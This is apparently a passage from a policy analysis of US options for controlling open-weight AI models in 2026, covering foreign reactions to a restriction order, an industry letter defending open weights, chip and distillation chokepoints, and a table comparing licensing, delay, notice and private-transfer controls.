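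The comparison with Huawei is imperfect because a company that has downloaded Qwen can keep running its copy even if Alibaba withdraws all support. That makes it more independent than a customer of a closed American model. The developer of an open model gains influence through later versions, paid hosting and the habits of engineers. American developers would lose some of that influence if a licensing requirement kept their best open models off the market, though not much if it covered only a few exceptional models.

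### How foreigners reacted to the June order

The June 2026 order against Anthropic gives some idea of how people abroad respond when the US government restricts a model. The next day, Zhipu published GLM-5.2 under a permissive license and promoted it as a model anyone could use across borders. A day after that, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model based on Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls."

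Graylin and Rosenwasser, who collected these examples, wrote that none of this was a coincidence. That is believable for the advertising, especially given Sakana's slogan, but much less so for the models themselves, because Zhipu could hardly have trained GLM-5.2 overnight. The order seems to have given companies a good sales pitch for products they were about to launch anyway.

*Model Panic*, from the think tank R Street, claimed that the 18-day shutdown boosted Chinese developers of open models and showed that the US government had a "kill switch" for American AI. The boost is difficult to measure, since no figures show how many customers left American models because of the order. DeepSeek overtook Google on OpenRouter by number of requests in early August, but Chinese models had been gaining since 2024 and were cheap.

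The point about the kill switch is stronger. Commerce could cut off Fable 5 because Anthropic ran it, but a bank in Brazil that had downloaded an American open model would have kept its copy whatever Commerce did. American open weights are therefore about the safest American AI for foreigners who distrust Washington but don't want to rely on China. A license requirement would not take away the copies they have, but it would make them doubt whether they could get the next version.

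### The companies' letter

On July 24, 2026, more than 200 companies and other organizations published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open weights. The letter does not mention China, but Tech Policy Press explained that the campaign was a response to suggestions from some officials that they might restrict Chinese open models. The restrictions would be retaliation for Chinese companies allegedly training those models on the answers of closed American ones.

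The signatories argued that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answered that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in open models.

The first half of that answer is persuasive, since a security team may want to test its network without sending the details to another company. The second half relies too much on the comparison with open-source software. When someone finds a bug in a program, its maintainers can publish a fix that users will generally install, but people who want a model's help building a weapon will keep the old copy even if a corrected one is released.

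Most of the signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to companies that run models themselves. CoreWeave and other cloud companies rent out computers. Meta and the French company Mistral publish weights, and DoorDash uses them. Mozilla also signed, so its figures come from a participant in the debate.

OpenAI's signature is more surprising because the company mainly sells access to closed models, although it published an open one in 2025. Anthropic, by comparison, did not sign the letter. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, has called open weights "inherently decelerationist," meaning that they discourage investment in the most advanced models, according to a critical reply by the International Center for Law & Economics. His argument shows that there are also commercial interests in favor of licensing publication, since a license would protect companies with closed models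 from free competitors.

The signatories' interests do not make their arguments wrong, but in their letter they asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" without saying what evidence would make a restriction timely. Tech Policy Press agreed that banning open models was a terrible idea, but replied that open models should still have to meet the same risk-reduction requirements as closed ones.

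### Where a control could still work

Khawam argued in September 2026 that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a stage that is hard to avoid and that a government can monitor. An American company's posting of weights is a chokepoint only for American models. To affect Chinese models, the United States has to act on something that Chinese developers need before they publish.

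Chips are the obvious candidate for control, and BIS tightened its chip controls in November 2026 by covering overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies. Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that this approach works, noting that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of chip controls. They suggest that the controls pushed China into building cheaper models and giving them away. Chinese developers might have caught up faster with unlimited chips, so the narrower gap does not prove that the controls failed, but the controls did not stop those developers from publishing models close to the frontier.

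Chinese developers may also be improving their models by using closed American ones. The House Homeland Security Committee wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using fake accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. If that is a large part of how Chinese models improve, closing those accounts would do more to slow the spread of dangerous abilities than requiring American publishers to get licenses.

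The case for a license would also become much stronger if China stopped publishing its best models. Chinese officials considered this in the summer of 2026, though their October draft would make permission to publish nearly automatic. If they became stricter, the best models available to download would be American, and a US refusal to license a model would no longer lead people to use Kimi or Qwen instead.

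### Notice, delay and control of private transfers

Short of a full license requirement, the government could also require developers to notify it when they post weights, make them wait a fixed period before posting, or control private transfers but not publication. The table compares these options in five situations involving Zhipu and Larkspur, the hypothetical American developer.

| What happens | Full license to publish | Delay before posting | Notice | Control of private transfers only |
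|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkspur posts its best model | Officials can refuse | Officials can test it first | Officials know about it | No effect |
| Larkspur sells a private copy abroad | No effect | No effect | No effect | Officials can refuse |
| A thief posts Larkspur's weights | Illegal, but too late | Illegal, but too late | No warning | The theft may be illegal, but the copies remain |
| Zhipu posts a model in China | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
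| An American criminal uses a public model | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Requiring developers only to notify the government, as the US did for public encryption code in 2000, would burden them least, but it would not let officials stop publication. It also wouldn't help with the tracking problem that worried the House chairmen, because Zhipu and Alibaba would not notify the US government. A bill of materials from the American companies that use the models would be more useful for tracking.

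Delaying publication would give officials time to test a model and let the makers of important software use it to find and fix flaws in their products. Trump's June 2026 executive order already provides for a voluntary 30-day review of a model's hacking abilities before its launch, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. A mandatory version would give officials those 30 days even when a developer declines to volunteer.

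A 30-day delay followed by an automatic right to publish would work much better against hacking than against biological threats. A software company can fix a flaw in a month, but nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in that time. If the tests showed that a model could help someone make a pathogen, officials would need the power to refuse publication, and the delay would then become a licensing requirement.

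A delay also harms developers more than it may seem to. Ergo was 175 days behind when Amazon posted its weights, and a further month's wait would have put it 205 days behind. Developers who publish many small updates would be hurt most if each one had to wait, so the rule would need to exempt versions that add no significant abilities.

Controlling only private transfers would restore something like the diffusion rule's entry for closed weights. It would not restrict publication by Amazon, Meta and others, and it would protect the models in which the United States has its clearest lead. Fable 5.2 was 31 points ahead of the best open model in early December, and a foreign intelligence service would gain more from a secret copy of it than from anything it could download. The control would still not stop a developer from publishing such a model, or anyone from copying a closed model's abilities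 by asking it millions of questions.
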